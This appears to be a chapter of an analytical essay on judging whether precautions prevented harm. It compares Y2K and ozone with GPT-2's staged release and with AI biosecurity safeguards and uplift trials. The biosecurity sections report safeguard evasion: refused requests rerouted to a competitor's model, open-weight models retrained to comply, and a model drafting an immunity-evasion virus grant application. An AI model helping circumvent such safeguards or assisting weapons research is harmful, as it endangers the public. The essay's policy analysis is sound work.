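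Engineers understood each individual Y2K fault at least as well as chemists understood chlorine. They could set the clock forward on a test machine and watch it fail. But they lacked a tested account of how thousands of failures would combine in an economy full of people who could improvise. Anderson had one useful piece of evidence on this. When a bomb in the Bishopsgate area of London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms in the early 1990s, there were no reports of any going out of business, although computer companies had long claimed that an average firm could not survive for long without its computers.

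The ozone case also does not depend on one good year. Someone judging the treaty by a single season could have concluded that it was working or that it was failing, depending on the year. WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the least severe in over two decades. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reports a greater loss in 2026, which it attributes to the weather, and says that the long-term recovery is still on track.

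### Four ways to estimate what would have happened

The most direct method is to compare places that took precautions with places that took none, as Quiggin did. However, unprepared places usually gain some protection from their neighbours' precautions, and they may have been in less danger to begin with. The American council suggested that unprepared countries depended less on computers, which is plausible for very poor countries but, as Quiggin says, absurd for Italy.

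A lapse in a precaution can help settle whether it was needed. If measles returns to a town after parents stop vaccinating, few people there will go on calling the vaccine unnecessary. A gap in a precaution can provide similar evidence. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research warning that emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial feedstock, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. However, other things that affect the harm tend to change when a precaution lapses. For example, a town that has stopped vaccinating may also have lost its clinic. And no responsible government would suspend a precaution against a catastrophe just to test whether it was needed.

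Modelling what would have happened without the intervention avoids that problem, and it is the only one of the four methods that can describe a disaster nobody has ever seen. It needs a mechanism that scientists have tested separately from the disaster. Without one, the results only reflect the modeller's assumptions, however precise they look. Modellers also have to guess how people would have behaved, and those guesses are the weakest part of the ozone projections.

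The remaining method is to look for traces that a real danger would leave even when the precaution worked, such as faults found in testing, attempts that a safeguard blocked, and near misses. Traces are often available when no other evidence is, but they show only that something was wrong, not how much harm would have followed. Most of the faults at Cambridge were genuine but would have mattered very little. People who collect traces may also have an incentive to find them. One department wanted a new microwave oven for its staffroom, and some asked for replacement computers when others with the same model planned only to reset the date.

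These methods are most convincing in combination. Anderson's survey (traces) and Quiggin's comparison have different weaknesses but agree about small organisations, so together they make a stronger case against those organisations' Y2K spending than either does alone.

### Is AI the new Y2K?

Several commentators compared fear of AI to Y2K in 2026. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but argues that fear of it created a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now making money from anxiety about AI in the same way. Smith (2026) and Strom (2026) also make the comparison in their titles, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* and *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*. Some people who worry about AI instead argue that the date change went smoothly because programmers spent years making sure it would, and that AI needs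 the same effort.

Both sides draw on Y2K, a problem with a known fault and a known fix. The New York Review of Books explained before the event that the solution was conceptually straightforward, since programmers had to find every two-digit year and make it four digits. This was tedious, and embedded chips were harder to check, but nobody doubted that a corrected program would work. The date of the danger was also known. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in The Canberra Times, recounts that the Australian Treasury stayed calm partly because firms knew exactly when trouble would come and could plan around it. By contrast, the most serious AI dangers have no agreed probability, severity or date, and their remedies are unproven.

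Y2K ended quietly because most of the faults were mild and engineers repaired many of the others. Critics who infer from Y2K that AI will turn out the same way need some reason to think that its dangers are mild or that the repairs will work. Anderson had such a reason for Cambridge, because departments had checked their systems one by one, but nobody can yet check the dangers of future AI models that way.

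The Y2K comparison is just as awkward for the defenders, because the success of the Y2K repairs is no evidence that AI precautions will succeed. Under the expected-loss test, a remedy with a one in four chance of working is worth a quarter as much as one that is certain to work, however grave the danger. The defenders may still be right that AI needs a large effort, but much of that effort would have to go into finding out which remedies work, which was a minor part of the Y2K problem.

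The incentives differ too. Y2K managers had little to lose by overspending, while an AI developer that holds back a model can lose customers to a rival. That risk at least partly offsets the kind of pressure that inflated Y2K budgets, though a developer may still gain from making its products sound formidable.

Quiggin's rule about when to wait applies to AI better than either side's analogy does. He wanted vigorous repairs to the few systems that could not be allowed to fail, and watchfulness for everything else. Waiting to fix a system until it fails is reasonable for an AI that gives customers the wrong refund terms, since the company will hear about the error and can correct it the same week. But if an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, turns out to be dangerous, waiting is a bad policy because the developer can't recall the copies.

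## Was GPT-2's staged release an overreaction?

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, had to decide whether to publish a model that it could not recall once released. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue a few lines of text for a page or more. It turned an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story featuring an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and users typically needed a few tries to get a good passage.

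### The announcement and the headlines

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI worried that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and named misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. It gave no probability or date for any of these. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

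OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so their stories appeared together on Valentine's Day. The Guardian's headline included the word "may", and Slashdot repeated it as *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*. The next day, the Independent left the word out of its headline, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019).

The phrase "too dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's post. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the company's representatives later explained that they had not known the model was dangerous but had not been sure it was safe, and that they worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web still partly blamed OpenAI, because half of the company's email to journalists was about one model and the other half was about the ethics of releasing such models at all. That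 criticism seems fair, since a company that withholds a particular model and gives misuse as the reason can expect readers to conclude that the model is dangerous.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI had no release schedule at the start. It described its plan as a staged release only in May, when it published the next version. The table shows the size of each version in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. (OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

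| Month in 2019 | Largest version published | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It was not sure the decision was right |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

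Between releases, OpenAI let four outside research groups study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's fake news. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. In a longer report in November, OpenAI put the figure at about 66% for the 355-million version and about 75% for the two larger ones. The Cornell team also gave each version a credibility score out of ten. The score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million version to 6.72 for the 774-million version, but only to 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said this small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

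The percentages come from articles that a person had picked from the better samples. They show that GPT-2 could help a forger who was willing to sort through its output, but someone that patient could have written the articles without it. People feared that fake news would become cheap enough to produce in bulk, and a survey of hand-picked articles provides little evidence about that.

Another group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. This confirmed that the model could be made to produce such propaganda, but it didn't show that any extremist group wanted to use it.

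OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone because most of the posts it flagged could be human-written if machine-written posts were rare. Suppose one social media post in 100 is machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. In 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 that people wrote, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% would be. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

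OpenAI monitored online discussion for signs of actual misuse. It found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of anyone doing it. In its November report, OpenAI concluded that low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its monitoring was less reliable for detecting groups able to do serious damage. A state propaganda agency, for example, has little reason to discuss its plans on a public forum, and it could have trained a similar model itself.

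### What critics said at the time

Many researchers thought OpenAI was advertising. Matt Gardner, who worked on language models, complained that journalists had seen the results early while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, jokingly asked whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could also spread fake news. By August, some in the field were calling the staged release a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

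The best evidence on OpenAI's motives is in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled colleagues urging the company in 2018 not to release the model before the American elections that November. If Cameron's memory is right, OpenAI did not invent the worry for the press. But Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", a chance to do something other than publish everything by default. OpenAI staff had also noticed Google researchers describing the generation of long, realistic articles as an exciting application, and wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did.

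These recollections come from people with a reputation to protect, and OpenAI stood to gain from attention because it was starting to raise private capital in 2019. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new capability without also claiming credit for it. Researchers who thought GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward therefore took the warning as a boast.

Others objected on behalf of open science. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay asking the company to publish the model, called the decision the end of the company's "love affair with open source". Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that withholding the model was the biggest danger because it kept researchers from preparing defences. Zellers's team built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, and showed that an adapted version could detect Grover's own output. Shevlane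 doubts that publication always helps defenders this much. Websites would have to run the detectors, users would have to care, and later models might imitate people too well for any detector to work.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai, made the case for releasing the model but took no position on whether OpenAI should have done so, and noted that OpenAI was also unsure. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could not be sustained unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they published.

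The most practical objection was that withholding GPT-2 would achieve nothing because others would soon copy it. An assistant professor at New York University was confident that one person with enough computing power could copy the model in a month or two.

### How long did the delay last?

The professor was nearly right. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him for free. He told Shevlane that he had thought of OpenAI as a big company hoarding information, and that the air of mystery had made copying the model more attractive.

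Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy the next day and described how propagandists might use GPT-2. Leahy accepted the point but still meant to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then argued that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm, but that AI researchers needed to get into the habit of caution before they built something truly dangerous. This changed Leahy's mind at once, and he kept the model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

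In August, Brown University graduate students Gokaslan and Cohen, with colleagues, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. On the usual measure of text prediction, it was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the next size down. The students had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, mostly on versions that were no better than their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make such a copy for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen subject or style, and the Grover team released its largest version, observing that similar models were already public.

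Google had a commercial reason to help. Shevlane found that all of these projects had used Google's cloud computing service, and one of the Brown students explained that papers on GPT-2-like models were good marketing for Google's chips. OpenAI had also prompted some of the copying. The Brown students and the Grover team had wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models after failing to get adequate access to it.

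Even so, several organisations followed OpenAI's lead. The start-up Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did the same out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought the risk of fake news was overemphasised. The chip maker Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the model. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2.

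The Brown students released their copy on 22 August, and OpenAI withheld the original until 5 November. The restriction protected almost nobody during those last eleven weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release.

### What happened once anyone could download it

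The GPT-2 case is more informative than most cases of heeded warnings because OpenAI eventually lifted the precaution and released the full model. If the restriction had been preventing harm, that harm should then have appeared. Anyone could retrain the full model on propaganda, as the Middlebury researchers had, but no wave of fake news written by GPT-2 followed.

Suppose someone starts with a 40% belief that free access to GPT-2 would lead to large-scale misuse. If the nine quiet months of staged release are as strong as evidence as the quiet year in the fraud example, they lower that belief only to 37.5%. If a real danger would have an 80% chance of producing visible misuse within a year of the model's full release, a quiet year after that release lowers the belief further, to about 11%.

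The second fall is steep because the example assumes people would notice the misuse. A flood of fake articles would attract attention, but a spammer who used GPT-2 to reword a few thousand emails might not, especially as the detectors were poor. If the chance of anyone noticing was only 30%, the belief would fall to about 30% instead of 11%. The lack of reported misuse after November 2019 is therefore strong evidence against large, conspicuous harm but much weaker evidence against petty fraud.

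GPT-2 was probably not very useful to propagandists, which would explain why the feared harm did not occur. Critics had said in February that its output was too unreliable, and they seem to have been right about this model. OpenAI's defenders could answer that the delay gave people time to prepare, but the main technical defence developed in those months was a detector that OpenAI thought too inaccurate to use alone.

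Even the smaller versions of GPT-2 could do some damage. In October 2019, before the full release, Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments for an American government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments received. Weiss was running an experiment and withdrew them, but a lobbyist could have used the same method in earnest. The staged release did not prevent this because the smaller models were already public.

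### Was the warning right about later models?

OpenAI had warned about large language models in general, and in November 2019 it added that it thought people would be more likely to misuse text generators if the output became more reliable and coherent. The output later improved in these ways, and misuse followed.

Spam is the clearest example. Barracuda, an email security company, and researchers at Columbia University estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025. The share was 14% for attacks in which a criminal poses as a colleague or business partner to obtain a payment. These figures depend on a detector, which can misclassify messages, and they don't measure whether spam now does more harm. The AI-written messages had fewer grammatical errors and a more formal tone, but conveyed no more urgency than the others.

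There is good evidence on propaganda too. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examines a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After its operators began using an OpenAI model in 2023 to rewrite other outlets' stories, they published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found these articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is very close to OpenAI's fear in 2019 that propaganda would become cheaper to produce without losing quality.

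Anthropic, another AI developer, reported in 2025 that a commercial influence service had used its model Claude to run more than 100 false personas on social media. The operators used Claude to choose when each account should comment, like or share, and what it should write. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the same user's other requests revealed an operation against critics of the Chinese government that appeared to involve hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts.

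Most public knowledge of such operations comes from companies monitoring their own services. Those companies can't see how people use downloaded models, so the known cases are probably a minority. But the known operations mostly attracted small audiences. AI has made propaganda and spam cheaper to produce, but there is little evidence that it has made them much more effective.

These campaigns count against critics who dismissed the idea of AI-written disinformation as a fantasy. They don't show that withholding GPT-2 was right, because the people running them used far better models.

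Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, reached a similar view. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes from an essay in which Clark argues that if people understand the technology, the AI risks they forecast will happen at some point. But Clark thinks they have a poor record of judging when, on what scale and how severely, and calls this "a big problem" when they use imagined future risks to justify present policy. The GPT-2 case fits this view, at least on timing. The misuse became well documented around four years after the warning, when the restrictions on GPT-2 were already irrelevant. Willison notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for about $20.

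The first half of Clark's verdict is too generous, though. OpenAI's list of four misuses was specific enough for people to recognise them when they occurred. But it was too vague to be proved wrong, because it gave no date, scale or measure of severity, and almost any later misuse would seem to fulfil it.

### Was the delay worth its cost?

The staged release had modest downsides. Users had the smaller versions throughout, and by July 2019 a developer had used GPT-2 to build a tool that completed lines of code. The delay mainly hurt researchers, who either waited for the larger versions or used time and computing power to build copies. Some also thought the headlines had damaged public trust in their field, and GPT-2 later became a common example for people who think AI companies raise false alarms.

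The benefit was also limited. A delay of a few months prevents only the harm that would have occurred in those months, unless people use the time to prepare. OpenAI used it to prepare on a small scale, through the credibility surveys, the detector and the Middlebury study. Cameron told Shevlane that in April 2019 a colleague had pointed out the company was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about release.

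In February 2019, nobody knew how persuasive the model's text would be or who would want it. OpenAI later published an account of its approach to safety that presented GPT-2 as a case of outsized caution. Soon afterward, in March 2025, Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release at OpenAI and had since left, replied that releasing the full model at once would probably have been fine in hindsight, but that this did not make it responsible given what the company knew in 2019. He also said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

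Brundage was defending his own work, but his reasoning is sound. Judging the February decision by the lack of apparent harm after November would be outcome bias. The precaution was minor and temporary, and OpenAI could reverse it at any time, whereas it could never have taken back a published model. Even a small chance of serious misuse therefore justified waiting a few months. His argument does not apply to the final eleven weeks, when OpenAI already knew that a near-equivalent model was public.

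The remaining benefit is the one that persuaded Leahy, the creation of a norm. The evidence that others changed their behaviour is reasonably good. In early 2020 Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not release a 17-billion-parameter model, a decision Cameron attributed to worries about text generation. Shevlane suspects this was largely because large companies feared bad publicity and had the power to stop their researchers from publishing. University groups lack that power, and the Brown students published.

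Whether the norm was a good thing depends on whether any later models were dangerous to publish. If some were, practising on a fairly harmless one was a sensible use of a few months. If none were, OpenAI helped to make a useful science more secretive and gave large companies a respectable reason to keep their best work to themselves. What happened with GPT-2 can't settle which is true. Another problem with the argument from norms is that it would have justified withholding GPT-2 even if everyone had known the model was safe. OpenAI did tell the public that it was experimenting with publication norms, but it gave malicious use as the reason for holding the model back, and people remembered that reason.

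OpenAI could have achieved more by giving researchers better access to GPT-2, which would have removed one motive for copying the model and helped the company learn more about the risks. It found a way to provide such access in 2020 with GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let people use it over the internet, so it could watch for misuse and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

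## Have safeguards against biological misuse prevented anything?

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, can block dangerous requests without withholding the whole model. Since 2025 the leading developers have blocked requests most strictly in biology, because they fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and start a pandemic. Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Both defenders of the safeguards and people who think the danger was exaggerated can cite this as support.

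### The warnings and the safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used before, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Small AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways round the classifiers, and tightened its security to stop thieves from copying the model and running it without the classifiers. The classifiers are meant to stop extended help with a weapons project, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

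Anthropic claimed little about the danger itself. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. That September, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), it placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

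OpenAI gave a similar warning in June 2025, saying in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach a level it calls "High". According to the definition quoted by BGR, a technology news site, a High model could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" who want to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, o3, was still below that level. In July the company began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. OpenAI had already explained why it would not wait for such evidence, saying in a passage quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs".

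Anthropic's claims grew stronger in 2026. In June it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public form, had classifiers that blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic gave the less restricted form, Claude Mythos 5, only to a few trusted partners. In August it wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives similar reasons for supplying that model, released in November, only to vetted organisations. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI also promises advanced biological abilities to institutions it trusts.

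Anthropic uses two easily confused thresholds for these models. The lower one is the ability to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having this ability. A model would reach the higher threshold if it could stand in for rare expert talent. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, fell short of that. The distinction matters for interpreting Anthropic's statement in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user. ASL-3 was mainly a precaution against help for novices, so the statement doesn't show that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

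Nearly all of these statements are capability claims. Neither company put a probability or a date on an attack.

### What would have to be true

For a safeguard to have prevented an attack, four things must all be true:

1. The model gives real uplift, meaning that people do better with it than with other resources such as web search.
2. Somebody who wants to cause harm tries to use it.
3. The help removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.
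4. The safeguard denies them that help, and they don't get it somewhere else.

The safeguards can be said to have already worked only if all four claims are true, so a critic has to refute only one. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard needs only a fair chance that all four are true, because a pandemic would be so harmful.

### Uplift in written tests

The early trials used much weaker models and found that they gave little help. In an OpenAI study published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the research institute RAND had twelve teams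 spend 80 hours each planning a hypothetical attack, and those with a model's help did not produce significantly better plans than those with only the internet.

In 2025 the results began to change. Researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to the main finding, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 410*, expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the experts. The comparison somewhat favours the model because the researchers had discarded any question that more than two-thirds of experts could answer, but the model still solved many problems that specialists found hard.

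A model can score well on a test without being useful to a beginner, so Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the others worked without Claude. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures. However, trials of this kind had typically involved only eight to ten people.

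*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The researchers gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of written and computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI beat the experts. Participants could tell which group they were in, and the answers to a few questions turned out to be online, but those flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

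The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices must have been asking the wrong questions or overruling correct answers.

### Uplift in the laboratory

Making a virus also takes physical work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory, where eight people carried out basic procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those without it, but both groups did surprisingly well. Eight people are too few to show much about whether Claude helps. Anthropic took the result as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed.

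A much larger trial soon cast doubt on that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

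Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

This is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. So few succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate at a typical task by about 1.4, which is far below 4.16, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

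The trial is unusually useful for judging the warnings of 2025 because the AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and o3 with the safety classifiers off. They had roughly the help that ASL-3 kept from the public. If that help had turned most beginners into competent virologists, the trial would have shown it. In a companion survey, biologists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to succeed. They greatly overestimated both figures and the difference between them.

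The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed, but cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recreating a known virus. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In most biology tests, experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. But a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often gave wrong answers to one kind of design problem. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

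Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so extra practice may not have helped much.

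A large improvement in one skill can have only a small effect on a long project. Suppose a project has five steps and a beginner has a 60% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 8%. If AI raises the chance at one step to 90%, the total rises only to about 12%. A written test of that step would show a large gain, but most beginners would still fail at least one of the other four. To make success likely, AI would have to help with most of the steps.

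This is why the third condition on the list is the hardest to establish. Hong and colleagues' participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials in secret, so the trial left out some of the obstacles an attacker would face. Anthropic replies that cheaper supplies and standard kits have lowered several material barriers, so that attackers' lack of know-how is now a larger part of what protects us. If so, even a modest gain in know-how matters more than it once did.

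An attacker might also be a trained scientist from a neighbouring field who lacks one particular skill. That person is a greater worry than the average beginner because they could gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues found no sign in their trial that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and nearly all of their participants were close to beginners.

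### Would anyone try?

A few groups have attempted biological attacks. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the best-known American case, in which members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill people with biological agents in the early 1990s, failed, and attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead.

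Aum's failure with biological weapons can support either side of the argument. The cult had intent, money and trained scientists but still lacked something, which a patient expert adviser might have supplied. Its failure despite those resources may also mean that advice is only a small part of what an attacker needs.

Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. These governments already employ experts, so they would gain little from a model that teaches novices, but they might gain a great deal from one that speeds up expert research. That possibility is one reason for the stricter limits on the 2026 models.

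### Blocked requests and banned accounts

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed public report so far on what its biology safeguards had caught. It described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better, working at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts.

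These cases are evidence of a possible danger, as were the faults that programmers found before the year 2000. They show that working scientists want these models badly enough to evade controls, but Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that the viruses already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He said it was impossible to tell what connection, if any, the work had with a weapons programme. Researchers may hide their location because their work is secret, or because they want the same tools as their American colleagues.

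Some of the press coverage was less careful. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, stated the misuse as fact, much as some headlines about GPT-2 had dropped the word "may". The Engadget article does quote Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". The New York Times kept the word "possible" in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and reported that Anthropic was uncertain about the researchers' aims.

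A blocked request doesn't mean the work stopped, either. The developer of the platform for life scientists added a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and the operator was back within days of the ban. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to write a complete grant application for altering a family of viruses to evade immunity. In a third, the classifiers did limit a researcher planning bird flu experiments to Anthropic's weakest models, but the researcher still got some kind of help for weeks.

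Counting blocked requests would reveal even less. Suppose that one in a million people who ask a model about biology wants to hurt someone, and that a classifier stops 99% of them but wrongly stops 1% of everyone else. It would stop about 10,000 innocent people for each would-be attacker. A developer could truthfully report millions of blocked requests without having encountered an attacker. The count also leaves out anyone who got past the classifier, and anyone who knew about the safeguards and never asked.

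### How well do the safeguards hold?

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. This is a bad result for developers that rely on training a model to refuse. It is weaker evidence about ASL-3, because only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, and because participants answered separate test questions, while the classifiers are supposed to detect extended weapons projects.

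Anthropic reported that its classifiers could substantially reduce successful attempts to trick the model, but it expected people to keep finding new methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says researchers are still studying how to measure how well such safeguards withstand attack. Even if a classifier were perfect, an attacker it blocked could look for a model without one.

### Open-weight models as a comparison

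Quiggin judged the year-2000 repairs by looking at countries that had made few of them. Open-weight models offer a similar comparison in biology. Their developers often train them to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to comply, and the developer can't monitor how people use it or revoke their access.

It is only partly clear how good these models are at biology. In August 2025 OpenAI retrained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. The retrained model did worse than o3, which was below the High level, and only slightly better than open-weight models that were already available. In November 2026 the start-up Reflection released Beam, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests across all subjects, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection also compared Beam with the Chinese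 open-weight model Kimi K3 in a small trial without laboratory work, and found no significant difference in how much they helped.

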